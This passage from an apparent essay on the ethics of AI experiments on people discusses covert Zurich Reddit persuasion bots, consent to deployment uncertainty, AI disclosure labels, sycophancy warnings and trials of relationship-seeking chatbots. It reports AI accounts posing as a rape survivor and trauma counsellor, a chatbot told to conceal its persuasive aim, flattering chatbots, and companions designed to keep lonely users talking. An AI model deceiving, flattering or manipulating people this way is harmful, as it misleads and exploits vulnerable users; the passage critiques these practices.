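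Even on Morris's account, Koko would have struggled to get a waiver. A board might have found the risk minimal because a human checked each reply, or it might have hesitated because some recipients could have been suicidal. Koko would have had more trouble showing that it needed a waiver. It was willing to label the messages, so it couldn't argue that telling people about the AI would ruin the test. Its bot was already exchanging messages with each recipient and could have asked, "May your helper use AI to write to you?" Anyone who said no should then have received an ordinary reply, because people who refuse to take part in research aren't supposed to lose help they would otherwise get.

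### Zurich's covert accounts on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum bans undisclosed AI. Its moderators later reported 1,783 comments from 34 accounts. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the system worked. For each post, language models wrote sixteen candidate replies, another model picked the one it rated most persuasive, and the system posted it after a random delay. In one version, a model first guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history.

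In one prompt, the team told the model that it didn't need to worry about ethics or privacy because the users had given informed consent and donated their data, though the users had done neither.

The university's ethics committee had seen the plan and, by the university's account, called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the team broke the forum's rule. The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and said its committee would review such work more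 strictly. The committee had at first opposed suppressing the results because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important, but the team decided not to publish them.

The comments make "minimal risk" harder to accept. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of them from the released archive. In 43 percent, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own, and in 46 percent it referred to the other person's characteristics. A language model did the labelling, though Jaidka and Ahmed checked a sample of 100 identity labels and found no systematic errors. The moderators' examples included accounts posing as a rape survivor and as a trauma counsellor, but the percentages also cover much milder claims, such as working in tech. All the first-person claims of this kind were false, because a model has no job, childhood or trauma, and a rape survivor who replied with her own story would have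 been deceived about who she was confiding in.

The study also does badly on the other conditions. The researchers didn't need the profiles to find out whether AI could persuade people, because another version of their system worked without profiles. The waiver would have overridden users' reasonable reliance on a rule against hidden bots. The researchers disclosed the study to the moderators, who told users weeks later.

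Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that individual consent may not be enough in such places, because an experiment can also harm a community that depends on people being who they claim to be. They suggest consulting the community first. That seems sensible as an extra step, but it couldn't replace asking the people involved, because moderators who approve a study would be letting strangers profile other people's posting histories.

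### Whether the secrecy was necessary

The Zurich team defended the secrecy as necessary for a realistic test. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied much the same question with an ethics committee's approval and participants' informed consent. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. They received about £12 an hour and could stop after the second exchange. The AI moved opinions on British policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, four of them world champions.

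Researchers don't have to recruit people in secret to keep them uncertain about whether they are talking to a human. The consent form can state that the chat partner may be a human or an AI and that participants won't find out which during the chat. This reveals very little, because each participant still doesn't know which one she is talking to.

Consent also made some things easier to learn. Because Hackenburg and colleagues had enrolled their participants, they could contact them again, and 2,782 people rated their opinions again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The Zurich team relied on users publicly conceding that a reply had changed their view, which doesn't show how long the change lasted. The team also couldn't be sure that the accounts it argued with belonged to humans.

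The Zurich researchers could answer that paid volunteers discussing assigned topics aren't like people defending their own opinions on a forum they care about. Hackenburg and colleagues partly concede this, noting that people who wouldn't opt in might respond differently. Secrecy is necessary by definition if the question is whether AI can persuade people who have no reason to suspect it. But a researcher can make secrecy necessary for almost any study by writing it into the question. An ethics board therefore has to ask whether answering that version of the question justifies what the study does to people, and the Zurich committee's advice suggests it had doubts.

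The Zurich team could have used a less intrusive design. In its persuasion tests, OpenAI had used existing r/ChangeMyView posts and paid people to rate AI replies to them, so the original posters never interacted with the AI. With the moderators' agreement, the Zurich team could also have invited members to join a six-month study in which some replies to their posts might come from hidden AI accounts. Most volunteers would probably have stopped thinking about it after a few weeks. Even then, the accounts should not have posed as rape survivors. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive, so the team could at least have tried openly labelled accounts first.

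### Releasing a model as an experiment on its users

All three cases involved a deliberate test. Some writers argue that releasing a poorly understood AI system is also an experiment, even if the company gives everyone the same version.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel develops this idea most carefully in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of operating it and can't easily estimate its risks and benefits before it is in use. Society then learns the technology's effects by using it. An AI companion with a new personality fits this definition well, because no laboratory study can show how two years of nightly conversations will affect lonely people.

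The Belmont commission would have resisted calling deployment an experiment. It held that a procedure isn't research just because it is new or untested, and a company that releases a model and sells subscriptions to it isn't testing a hypothesis. But the commission also said that radically new procedures should be formally studied at an early stage to find out whether they are safe and effective. On that view, a company that releases a new kind of AI companion ought to study its effects, and the release falls outside the definition of research only because the company hasn't done so.

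Van de Poel doesn't rely mainly on individual consent, because one person's refusal can't keep a technology out of her society. His sixteen conditions for acceptable experiments include informing the people affected, letting them influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and getting approval from a democratically legitimate body. He also asks experimenters to contain the risks, scale up deliberately, keep monitoring and be willing to stop. A company that releases a new AI companion to ten million people on the first day gives up most of the protection that deliberate scaling provides, even if its consent screen is good.

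The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reaches the harsher conclusion that the experiment is unethical even if developers ask for consent. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argues that there are limits to how well anyone can explain, predict or control advanced AI. He has said in interviews that this makes valid consent impossible, because people have to understand what they are consenting to and nobody can tell them what such a system will do.

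### Consent to disclosed uncertainty

Early drug trials are a good counterexample to Yampolskiy's argument about consent. Neither the researchers nor the first people to take a new drug can know what it will do to them. But the participants can understand that nobody has tried it in humans, that animal tests went well and that it might still injure them. The Common Rule provides for this by having researchers warn of unforeseeable risks. A person who agrees on those terms has knowingly authorised a gamble. Maya could do the same if the company told her that nobody has studied what years with a companion do to people.

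However, drug trials don't rely on consent to uncertainty alone. In 2006, six healthy men in London received a drug called TGN1412, in doses given about ten minutes apart. All six developed organ failure but survived. Investigators afterwards recommended giving a risky new drug to one person first and waiting before giving it to the next. The men had agreed to take an untested drug, but that didn't make the dosing schedule safe. Chatbot companies that adopt the idea of consent to uncertainty would also need to adopt the small first groups and the monitoring, and to tell existing users when a change of model makes the old evidence out of date.

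Yampolskiy's argument is stronger for risks to people outside the conversation, and he is mainly worried about AI that could harm everyone. Maya can accept risks to herself, as a trial volunteer does, but she can't accept a risk of catastrophe on behalf of her neighbours. If a model posed such a risk, its users' consent would not make the release acceptable, however many of them agreed. This is one reason van de Poel turns to public bodies. For the ordinary harms of a companion, which fall mostly on its user, disclosing the uncertainty seems a workable basis for consent.

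### Meyer's objection

Michelle Meyer, a legal scholar and bioethicist, thinks much of the outrage about company experiments is misplaced. In *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (2015), she describes an "A/B illusion". People object when a company gives half its users A and half B to see which is better, but accept it when the company gives everyone A with no evidence. Users who get an untested A are no safer, and nobody learns anything. Facebook's ordinary feed was already affecting people's moods in 2012, and the company wanted to know whether seeing friends' happy posts made users miserable. Meyer argued that an ethics board could properly have approved the study without full consent.

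She and colleagues later tested the illusion in *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (2019), which reports sixteen studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director who wants to reduce catheter infections could print safety steps on doctors' badges or hang them on a poster. Participants thought it less appropriate for him to assign patients randomly to the two options and compare the results than to impose either option on everyone.

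This is a serious problem for any rule that requires consent only for tests. If Julian's company needed Maya's permission to try the pleading version on half its subscribers, but not to give it to all of them, it would have a reason to stop measuring. More people would then get the pleading Julian, and nobody would find out how it affected them.

People may still have something to object to. In *Critical Condition* (2020), Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn found that people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked its worst condition. The two sets of findings conflict on whether people object to experiments as such, and the wording of the scenarios may partly explain why. But Mislavsky and colleagues' result fits the case of Julian rather well. Badges and posters are both harmless attempts to help patients, whereas a companion that pleads with a lonely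 woman to stay up is objectionable whether the company gives it to half its users or all of them.

A better rule would base the consent requirement on what the company does to people and why, whether or not there is a control group. A comparison of two typefaces in Maya's app would easily satisfy the waiver conditions, and asking her about it would waste her time. The version of Julian that pleads wouldn't satisfy them, because it might make a vulnerable subscriber lose a good deal of sleep, and the company could practicably ask for volunteers without telling them which version they had. The company should also have to ask before a full release, even though it could no longer call the pleading a test.

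## Whether people understand what the system is, and whether knowing protects them

Before the company behind Julian asks Maya to let Julian plead with her at bedtime, it has to decide what she needs to understand. She needs to know that Julian is an AI, how it works, and whose interests it serves, including that the company has set it up to keep her talking. She also needs some idea of how a year of such nights might affect her. A person can know any one of these things without the others. Maya knows that Julian is software, but nobody has told her about the pleading or the sleep she may lose.

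Most of the notice rules ensure only that people know the system is an AI. The bill before the North Carolina General Assembly would also require some information about how chatbots work, and companies that need a health licence would have to disclose the limits of their service and how humans oversee it. Julian's company could still get Maya's consent without telling her that it profits when she stays up.

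### ELIZA's users

ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords in what a person typed and turning the sentence into a question. When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "please go on". Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He concluded that even short exposure could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

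That is a strong phrase for what she did. She may have wanted privacy while she typed something personal, and the anecdote doesn't show that she believed anything false about the machine. In another of his stories, he suggested storing people's conversations with ELIZA to examine later, and they accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. They knew they were typing to a program, but they apparently hadn't considered who else might read what they typed.

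Weizenbaum had no comparison group, so his stories can't show whether reminding people what ELIZA was would have led them to confide less. Recent experiments can test this because they vary only what people are told.

### Labels and felt empathy

Telling people that a comforting message came from an AI makes it less comforting. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, by Rubin, Li and colleagues, reports nine studies with 6,282 people, who found the same AI-written messages more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that people felt less heard once they learned that a message came from an AI, according to a USC news release. For medical advice, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a small gap in perceived empathy, 0.27 standard deviations,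 between advice labeled "human" and advice labeled "AI".

Other experiments seem to conflict with these findings. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated AI-written relationship advice above human advice whichever label it carried, though 31 percent of them failed a recall check, so the label may not have been noticeable enough to affect the ratings. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared replies to other people's troubles and rated the AI replies as more compassionate, even when they knew who had written them. The findings are largely compatible, because a label can lower someone's opinion of an AI's message and still leave it above a human's if the AI's message was better to begin with.

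Few of these experiments gave people what they had asked for, or deliberately withheld it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them one or the other. Everyone knew which they had. After five minutes of texting, people rated the AI above the human on empathy, enjoyment and willingness to continue only if they had chosen an AI, though its replies to them weren't measurably more empathic. This gives companies a practical reason to ask people which they prefer. An employee who wanted a counsellor and got a chatbot may get less from it than a colleague who chose the chatbot, even if it sends them both the same replies.

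Knowing the partner was an AI didn't keep people from warming to it. After five minutes with an AI, people who had asked for a human rated its emotional support as highly as people who had chosen an AI did before their conversations. Shi and colleagues report that 70.1 percent of those who talked to an AI would choose one next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who talked to a human. But roughly two-thirds of participants had preferred an AI at the outset, so most of that gap seems to come from people who turned away from AI because they had talked to a human. A further study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, is better evidence that talking to an AI draws people towards it. Their preferences moved towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

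### Labels and persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is more consistent, and it suggests that labelling a message as AI-written does almost nothing to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and some saw no label. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI-labelled and unlabelled groups differed by 0.11 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

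Those people read a fixed text. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a live conversation in the week before Article 50 began to apply. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Its instructions told it to persuade people with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to. The chatbot was identical for everyone, and only the notice differed:

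| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A card before the chat and a banner during it, saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same card and banner, plus the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim | 6.3 points |

The label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. Between 98 and 99 percent of each group said so afterwards, including the group that saw no label. Almost 30 percent of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing one. But people couldn't have worked out the instructions for themselves. Those who saw them argued back more and found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, but they didn't get noticeably angrier.

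People who had seen the notice also wrote slightly more messages after the two compulsory rounds than people who hadn't. This is close to what informed consent should look like, since they knew the chatbot's purpose from the start and still let it change their minds a little. The 6.3 points that remained don't necessarily mean the disclosure failed, because some of the chatbot's arguments may have been good.

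The experiment can't show whether the stated position, the method or the order to conceal caused the effect. It also can't show how many people would have refused to chat at all, because everyone had to chat for two rounds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices, and that a company could misdescribe its purpose, so they want these disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They model this on the EU's rules on political advertising, which require an advertisement to name its sponsor but don't cover chatbots.

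### Warnings about flattery

Julian's arguments are about Maya herself, which may make them harder to resist than arguments for a policy. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, recruited people who had been in a real dispute, such as over excluding a friend, and analysed data from 2,610 of them. Each person discussed the dispute for eight turns with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner. A second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and wellbeing.

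The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, but they didn't detectably change how far people thought they were in the right, or whether they meant to apologise or put things straight.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may give a false sense of protection. The results are consistent with this but don't fully establish it. Before the experiment, they set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. For people's belief that they were in the right, the confidence intervals for both warnings extend to about 0.2, so the warnings could have had a small benefit that the experiment didn't detect.

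The warnings also made people slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again. This might matter more than the quarrel to someone seeking consent, who is asking people to decide whether to keep using the product. It would disappoint a regulator who hoped to mend friendships.

Showing people a chatbot's instructions halved its influence in one experiment, while a warning achieved little in the other, and the reason for the difference isn't clear. Perhaps the instructions worked better because they described what the chatbot was about to do in that conversation, whereas the banner described what it "may" do. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that a general warning doesn't feel personally relevant, because people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Or people may find it easier to discount an argument about taxes than to discount being told that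 they behaved well. A good next experiment would show people the flattering chatbot's instructions.

People can also learn a chatbot's goals too late. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for a month to a companion called Day without knowing about its conversational goals. Afterwards the researchers revealed the goals and the profiles Day had built of them. Some participants felt empowered, while others were disenchanted. Yun and colleagues propose that companions explain themselves when asked, so that people who enjoy the illusion can keep it. That suits someone who already suspects there is something to ask about, but Maya has no reason to ask whether the company is testing a version of Julian that pleads.

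### Whether reminders help or hurt

In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, disputed the assumption behind New York's law that repeated reminders that a companion isn't human make people less attached to it. The paper reports no new experiment. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the argument, and Higley (2026) interviewed Campos-Castillo about it in *Ask the expert*.

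They begin by observing that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. Interviews support this. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) reports that, in more than a year of research at the institute Data & Society, participants who used chatbots for emotional support were mostly not confused about what the chatbots were. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises posts by a user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion, knew it wasn't human, and still grieved when an update made it colder.

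Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that reminding people a chatbot is a machine could strengthen their attachment to it. People confide in a chatbot because it isn't human, and so won't judge them, tease them or turn their school or workplace against them. Confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer. Reminders may therefore encourage the disclosures that deepen the bond.

There is decent evidence that people expect less judgement from an AI. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants expected an AI to be much less judgemental than a human stranger (a difference of 0.71 standard deviations), and that expectation was one of the strongest predictors of whether they chose the AI. It is less clear whether people confide more in something labelled as a machine. As Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, Gabriella Warren-Smith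 and colleagues had 22 adults talk to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam. People wrote more to Sam and found Sam more comforting, even though most suspected both were bots.

That experiment is tiny, and it asked about work, health and goals, where people have little to be ashamed of. The result might reverse for secrets, because people fear being judged for them. The review *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* also notes that humanlike features in counselling chatbots sometimes make people disclose less. But the two parts of the argument against reminders seem to conflict. If Maya gains nothing from hearing that Julian isn't human because she already knows it, it is hard to see why hearing it would make her confide more. A reminder might make her think about the fact, but that could as easily make her feel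 distant from Julian as safe with him.

The most serious claim is that reminders could cause distress. Some users take comfort from a companion but are saddened by what it is, and someone who feels she has nobody else may feel lonelier each time the app reminds her. In extreme cases, the two researchers warn, a person told that a companion can't be reached in this reality might think of leaving this reality to join it. A young person who died by suicide had written of wanting to join a chatbot in its reality. Campos-Castillo cautions that outside stress and mental illness may explain both the chatbot use and the interest in other realities. Such cases are a good reason to test reminders on vulnerable people before requiring them every three hours, but they can't establish how often reminders do harm.

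In the two later banner experiments, a plain AI notice stayed on screen throughout the chat and had no detectable effect on how people felt about the chatbot. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's test, any change in warmth was smaller than about five points in a hundred. These results support the view that reminders are useless for most people, and give no sign that they hurt. However, the participants were paid and spent only a few minutes chatting about a policy or a quarrel, so they aren't much like the people New York's legislators had in mind, who talk to a companion chatbot for hours at a time.

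There is still a case for reminders. Karen Shen, a researcher quoted in UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), says that chatbots are so convincing that some users don't know they aren't real. A reminder gives those users the most important fact. Oduro also wants regular disclosures, but ones that state the system's limits, its risks to mental health and the signs of dependence. Companies would have to show them during emotionally heavy exchanges.

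Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder is most likely to hurt at that moment. But they are worried specifically about the reminder that the chatbot is not human, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Maya already knows that Julian is not human, and repeating it may be cruel when she is describing her loneliness at one in the morning. A message such as "You've been talking for four hours, and this app earns more when you stay" would give her information about the app without commenting on her feelings for Julian. The persuasion experiment gives some reason to think that a message about purpose would work better, though it measured political opinions, not attachment.

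### Telling people that a chatbot can't feel

North Carolina's bill would also have companies deny that a chatbot is sentient or has any emotions or preferences. There are sensible reasons for a flat denial. Writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* that talking about generative AI as if it were human is technically inaccurate and makes its harms worse. Many users see a mind in it. In *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, Reinecke describes a study in which 67 percent of participants attributed at least some conscious experience to ChatGPT. Yun and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which one in five American adults thought some AI systems were already sentient. If Maya believes Julian suffers when she closes the app, she may stay up for his sake, and a short, firm denial might free her to go to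 bed.

There is no agreed test for whether a system feels anything. *Tool or Companion?* presents, as one side of a debate, the common position that an AI's empathy can't be genuine because it comes from learned patterns of language instead of embodied emotion. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* criticises the assumption that only human activities have value for humans, and compares it with people's reluctance to credit animals with minds. In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that the language models of the time had a less than 10 percent chance of being conscious, and that the chance for their successors within a decade was considerably higher. Doubts like his don't show that Julian feels anything, but they do mean that a company making North Carolina's statement would be claiming more than anyone knows.

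The statement about preferences is worse, because in an everyday sense it is often false. A chatbot favours some replies over others if it reliably sides with the user, as in the experiment on quarrels, or always argues for the same policy. The bill's drafters presumably meant that a chatbot has no felt wishes of its own. But someone who reads that Julian has "no personal preferences" could reasonably conclude that Julian is neutral about whether she stays or goes, when the company has set it up to keep her there. The statement would then mislead her about whose interests Julian serves.

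If the statement about feelings turned out to be wrong, Maya's consent could still be valid, because a false belief undermines consent only if it matters to the decision. If she wanted company on Friday nights and would have talked to Julian either way, she has still knowingly accepted the risks to herself. Another subscriber might scream abuse at his companion every night because the company seeking his consent assured him that nothing could be hurt. He would have consented because of a false assurance, and might well have refused without it. If the companion turned out to be capable of suffering, his consent also couldn't settle what anyone owed it.

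A company could avoid the problem by telling users what is uncertain:

> Julian is a computer program. It was built to produce replies like "I love you," so those replies aren't evidence that it feels anything. Experts disagree about whether an AI could have feelings, and nobody has a reliable way to check. We earn money when you keep your subscription, and Julian's replies are designed to make you want to keep it.

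Consent based on this statement doesn't depend on which side of the debate is right, because the statement is true either way. It resembles the warning in an early drug trial that the drug may carry risks nobody can foresee. Its last sentence also states a fact the company knows for certain.

The uncertain wording could deepen a lonely reader's attachment where a flat denial would have cooled it, because the reader may remember only the words "nobody has a reliable way to check." But Reinecke doubts that a disclaimer can do much against the basic tendency to see minds in things. When Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people simple shapes moving around a screen, all but one described the shapes as characters who fought, chased and tried to escape. If the tendency is that strong, a flat denial protects people less than its supporters hope, and a company gives up little by being accurate.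 The uncertain wording therefore seems better for a law to require, unless a trial shows that it leaves people noticeably more attached.

### Checking that people have understood

A company that had to confirm its users' understanding, as North Carolina's bill would require, could borrow either of the two main methods tried in medicine. Staff can give patients a short quiz and correct their mistakes, or ask them to explain the plan in their own words, which clinicians call teach-back or repeat-back.

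In 2004, James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed 42 trials of ways to improve understanding among research volunteers. Quizzes with feedback improved people's scores in all five trials that tested them, and longer discussions did so in three of five. Videos and other multimedia helped in only three of twelve trials, and improved consent forms helped in six of fifteen. But Flory and Emanuel warned that the quiz trials may have measured rote memory, since people could learn the right answers without understanding them.

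Asking people to explain back what they have been told improves their comprehension modestly. Aaron Fink and colleagues published a trial in 2010 with 575 patients awaiting planned operations at American veterans' hospitals. Patients who had to repeat back what they had learned scored 71.4 percent on a comprehension test, compared with 68.2 percent for those who went through the standard process. Three points is a real gain for a procedure that takes little effort, but patients in both groups still got more than a quarter of the test wrong on average.

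For a chatbot, the choice of question probably matters more than the method. A quiz that asked whether Julian is human would catch almost nobody, if the British participants who recognised an AI without any label are a guide. It would also protect almost nobody, because 97.8 percent of those who saw the label could recall it afterwards and the chatbot moved them just as far. The company should ask about things Maya is likely to get wrong:

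- Julian asks you to stay for another half hour. Why might it do that?
- What would tell you that you were using Julian too much?
- Who can read what you write tonight?

Free answers can reveal mistakes that a multiple-choice question would leave out or include only as obviously wrong options. Maya might write, for example, that Julian asks her to stay because he gets lonely. Software can read that answer and respond to it. But the company would be marking the test, and it loses a subscriber whenever somebody reads an honest explanation and decides against Julian. An outside auditor could check a sample of the answers the company accepted.

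If Maya had to repeat the test at every new interaction, she would be typing the expected answers from memory by the third Friday. Flory and Emanuel found this flaw in the quiz trials. It would make more sense to test her again when there is something new to understand, such as a version of Julian that pleads.

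## Emotional dependence and free choice

Testing Maya's understanding again only helps if she is still free to refuse. Emotional dependence is a strong emotional need for a system, with distress when the system is absent or use that displaces other parts of life. The company should tell Maya about this risk before she starts. If she becomes dependent, that may weaken every later choice she makes about Julian, including the choice to stop. On the day she installs the app, she can easily walk away but can't know how Julian will affect her, and by the time she knows, walking away may be hard.

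How much the company owes her depends on how often this happens and on whether the product's design causes it.

### Four weeks with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

The best causal evidence comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which reports two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults. The trials used an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. To vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, the researchers added a "steering vector", a fixed pattern of numbers, to its internal activations as it wrote, and set the strength with a multiplier. At +1 the chatbot was warm, simulated emotion and claimed experiences it had never had. At 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal.

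In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about nine in ten finished. Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether people discussed their emotional lives or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered questions again roughly a month later.

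People who talked to a warm, relationship-seeking chatbot rated their first conversation 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than people who talked to a cold, relationship-avoiding one. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm chatbots and grown to like the cold ones. They never rated the warm chatbots as more helpful.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues use as their measure of separation distress. People with relationship-seeking chatbots scored about 6 points higher over the month. Distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and faster for the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when some sadness about losing a pleasant, paid routine is natural.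 But all participants were losing that routine, so it can't explain why those with relationship-seeking chatbots were sadder.

Researchers who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it, and Kirk and colleagues think the two diverged here. Over the weeks, people wanted the chatbot more, even though they enjoyed it less and felt less understood by it. At the end, 44 percent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. The odds of doing so were twice as high as among people who had talked to it only once, although Kirk and colleagues didn't randomise people between the two trials.

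After a month, people who talked to relationship-seeking chatbots had the same emotional health as people who talked to relationship-avoiding ones, to within about 0.05 standard deviations. Their social health, which covered loneliness and contact with other people, didn't detectably differ either. Right after a conversation, the relationship-seeking chatbots lifted people's mood slightly more, but this benefit faded. People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who argued about policy. But they were no worse off than people who had a single conversation, so they may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

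### Attachment in people who had consented

People in these trials became attached even though their consent was better than almost any app obtains. All of them had given informed consent to research that an ethics committee had approved. They could press a "Report Harm" button during each conversation, which they used only for technical faults, and 93 percent said afterwards that they had enjoyed the study.

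The trials can't show whether the consent process slowed the attachment, because every participant went through it. They also don't show that a specific warning would fail, because participants received a long explanation of the study's aims at the end and may not have known at the start that attachment was being studied. Still, nobody should have expected consent to prevent attachment, since agreeing to a risk doesn't in itself reduce it.

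A month of using relationship-seeking chatbots also made AI assistants in general seem more conscious to people, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. It moved them 4.9 points towards the view that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings, though most participants still thought they aren't. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this view.

In January, Maya might say in a quiz that Julian can't miss her when the app is closed. By March she might answer differently, possibly because she has spent two months talking to Julian. The company would then be relying on consent based on an understanding that its own product had since changed. It could ask her again, but it shouldn't do so through Julian.

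### Heavy users and lonely users

Ten minutes a day is very little compared with Maya's Fridays. Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI also ran a four-week trial, but let people use the chatbot for longer if they wished (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomised 981 people to type to ChatGPT or speak to a neutral or engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. None of these differences significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

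Talking to the chatbot for longer may have caused that last finding, but the researchers didn't randomise how long people talked, and someone having a lonely month may talk to ChatGPT more because of it. Kirk and colleagues changed the chatbot's personality directly and had twice as many participants, which is probably why they detected effects on attachment that Fang and colleagues didn't. Neither trial found a version of the chatbot that left people less lonely after a month.

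In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied use outside trials. They used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional content, without any human reading them, and surveyed 4,076 users. Most people used ChatGPT for neutral or practical purposes, while a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Very heavy use was associated with more signs of dependence, but the study can't separate cause from effect. It also concentrated on people who used the voice mode. Its advantage is that it included such heavy users, who are too rare to appear in large numbers in a trial that represents the whole population.

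Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Those who mainly used it for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively or confided in it a great deal. People with fewer close contacts were more likely to use it this way, so unhappiness may have led them to seek companionship there, instead of the reverse. Heavy use in general went with higher wellbeing, which suggests that counting hours alone would be a poor way to find people at risk.

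The survey also suggests that it is hard to know whom to warn. Only 11.8 percent of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using the platform, yet 51.0 percent described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". A company that warned only people who signed up for companionship would miss most of the users who came to see their chatbot as a companion.

There is also good evidence that AI companions help, at least for a while. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes five experiments by the business researcher De Freitas and colleagues, in which lonely people felt less lonely after using a chatbot. Ben Tappin describes two of them in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* In one, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube, or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell about as much with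 the chatbot as with the stranger, and it didn't fall in the other two groups. In the other experiment, people who talked to GPT-4 daily for a week were less lonely on most days than people who didn't.

Tappin argues that a chatbot's effect depends on what it replaces, and none of the experiments compared using one with seeing friends or family. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which an AI companion took time and energy away from human relationships for some groups. Tappin's objection also applies to Kirk and colleagues, who mainly compared warm chatbots with cold ones.

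These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a conversation can relieve someone's loneliness for an evening even if a month of conversations leaves them just as lonely and wanting more. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a similar pattern among long-term users. A consent form that mentioned only the comfort or only the dependence would mislead people.

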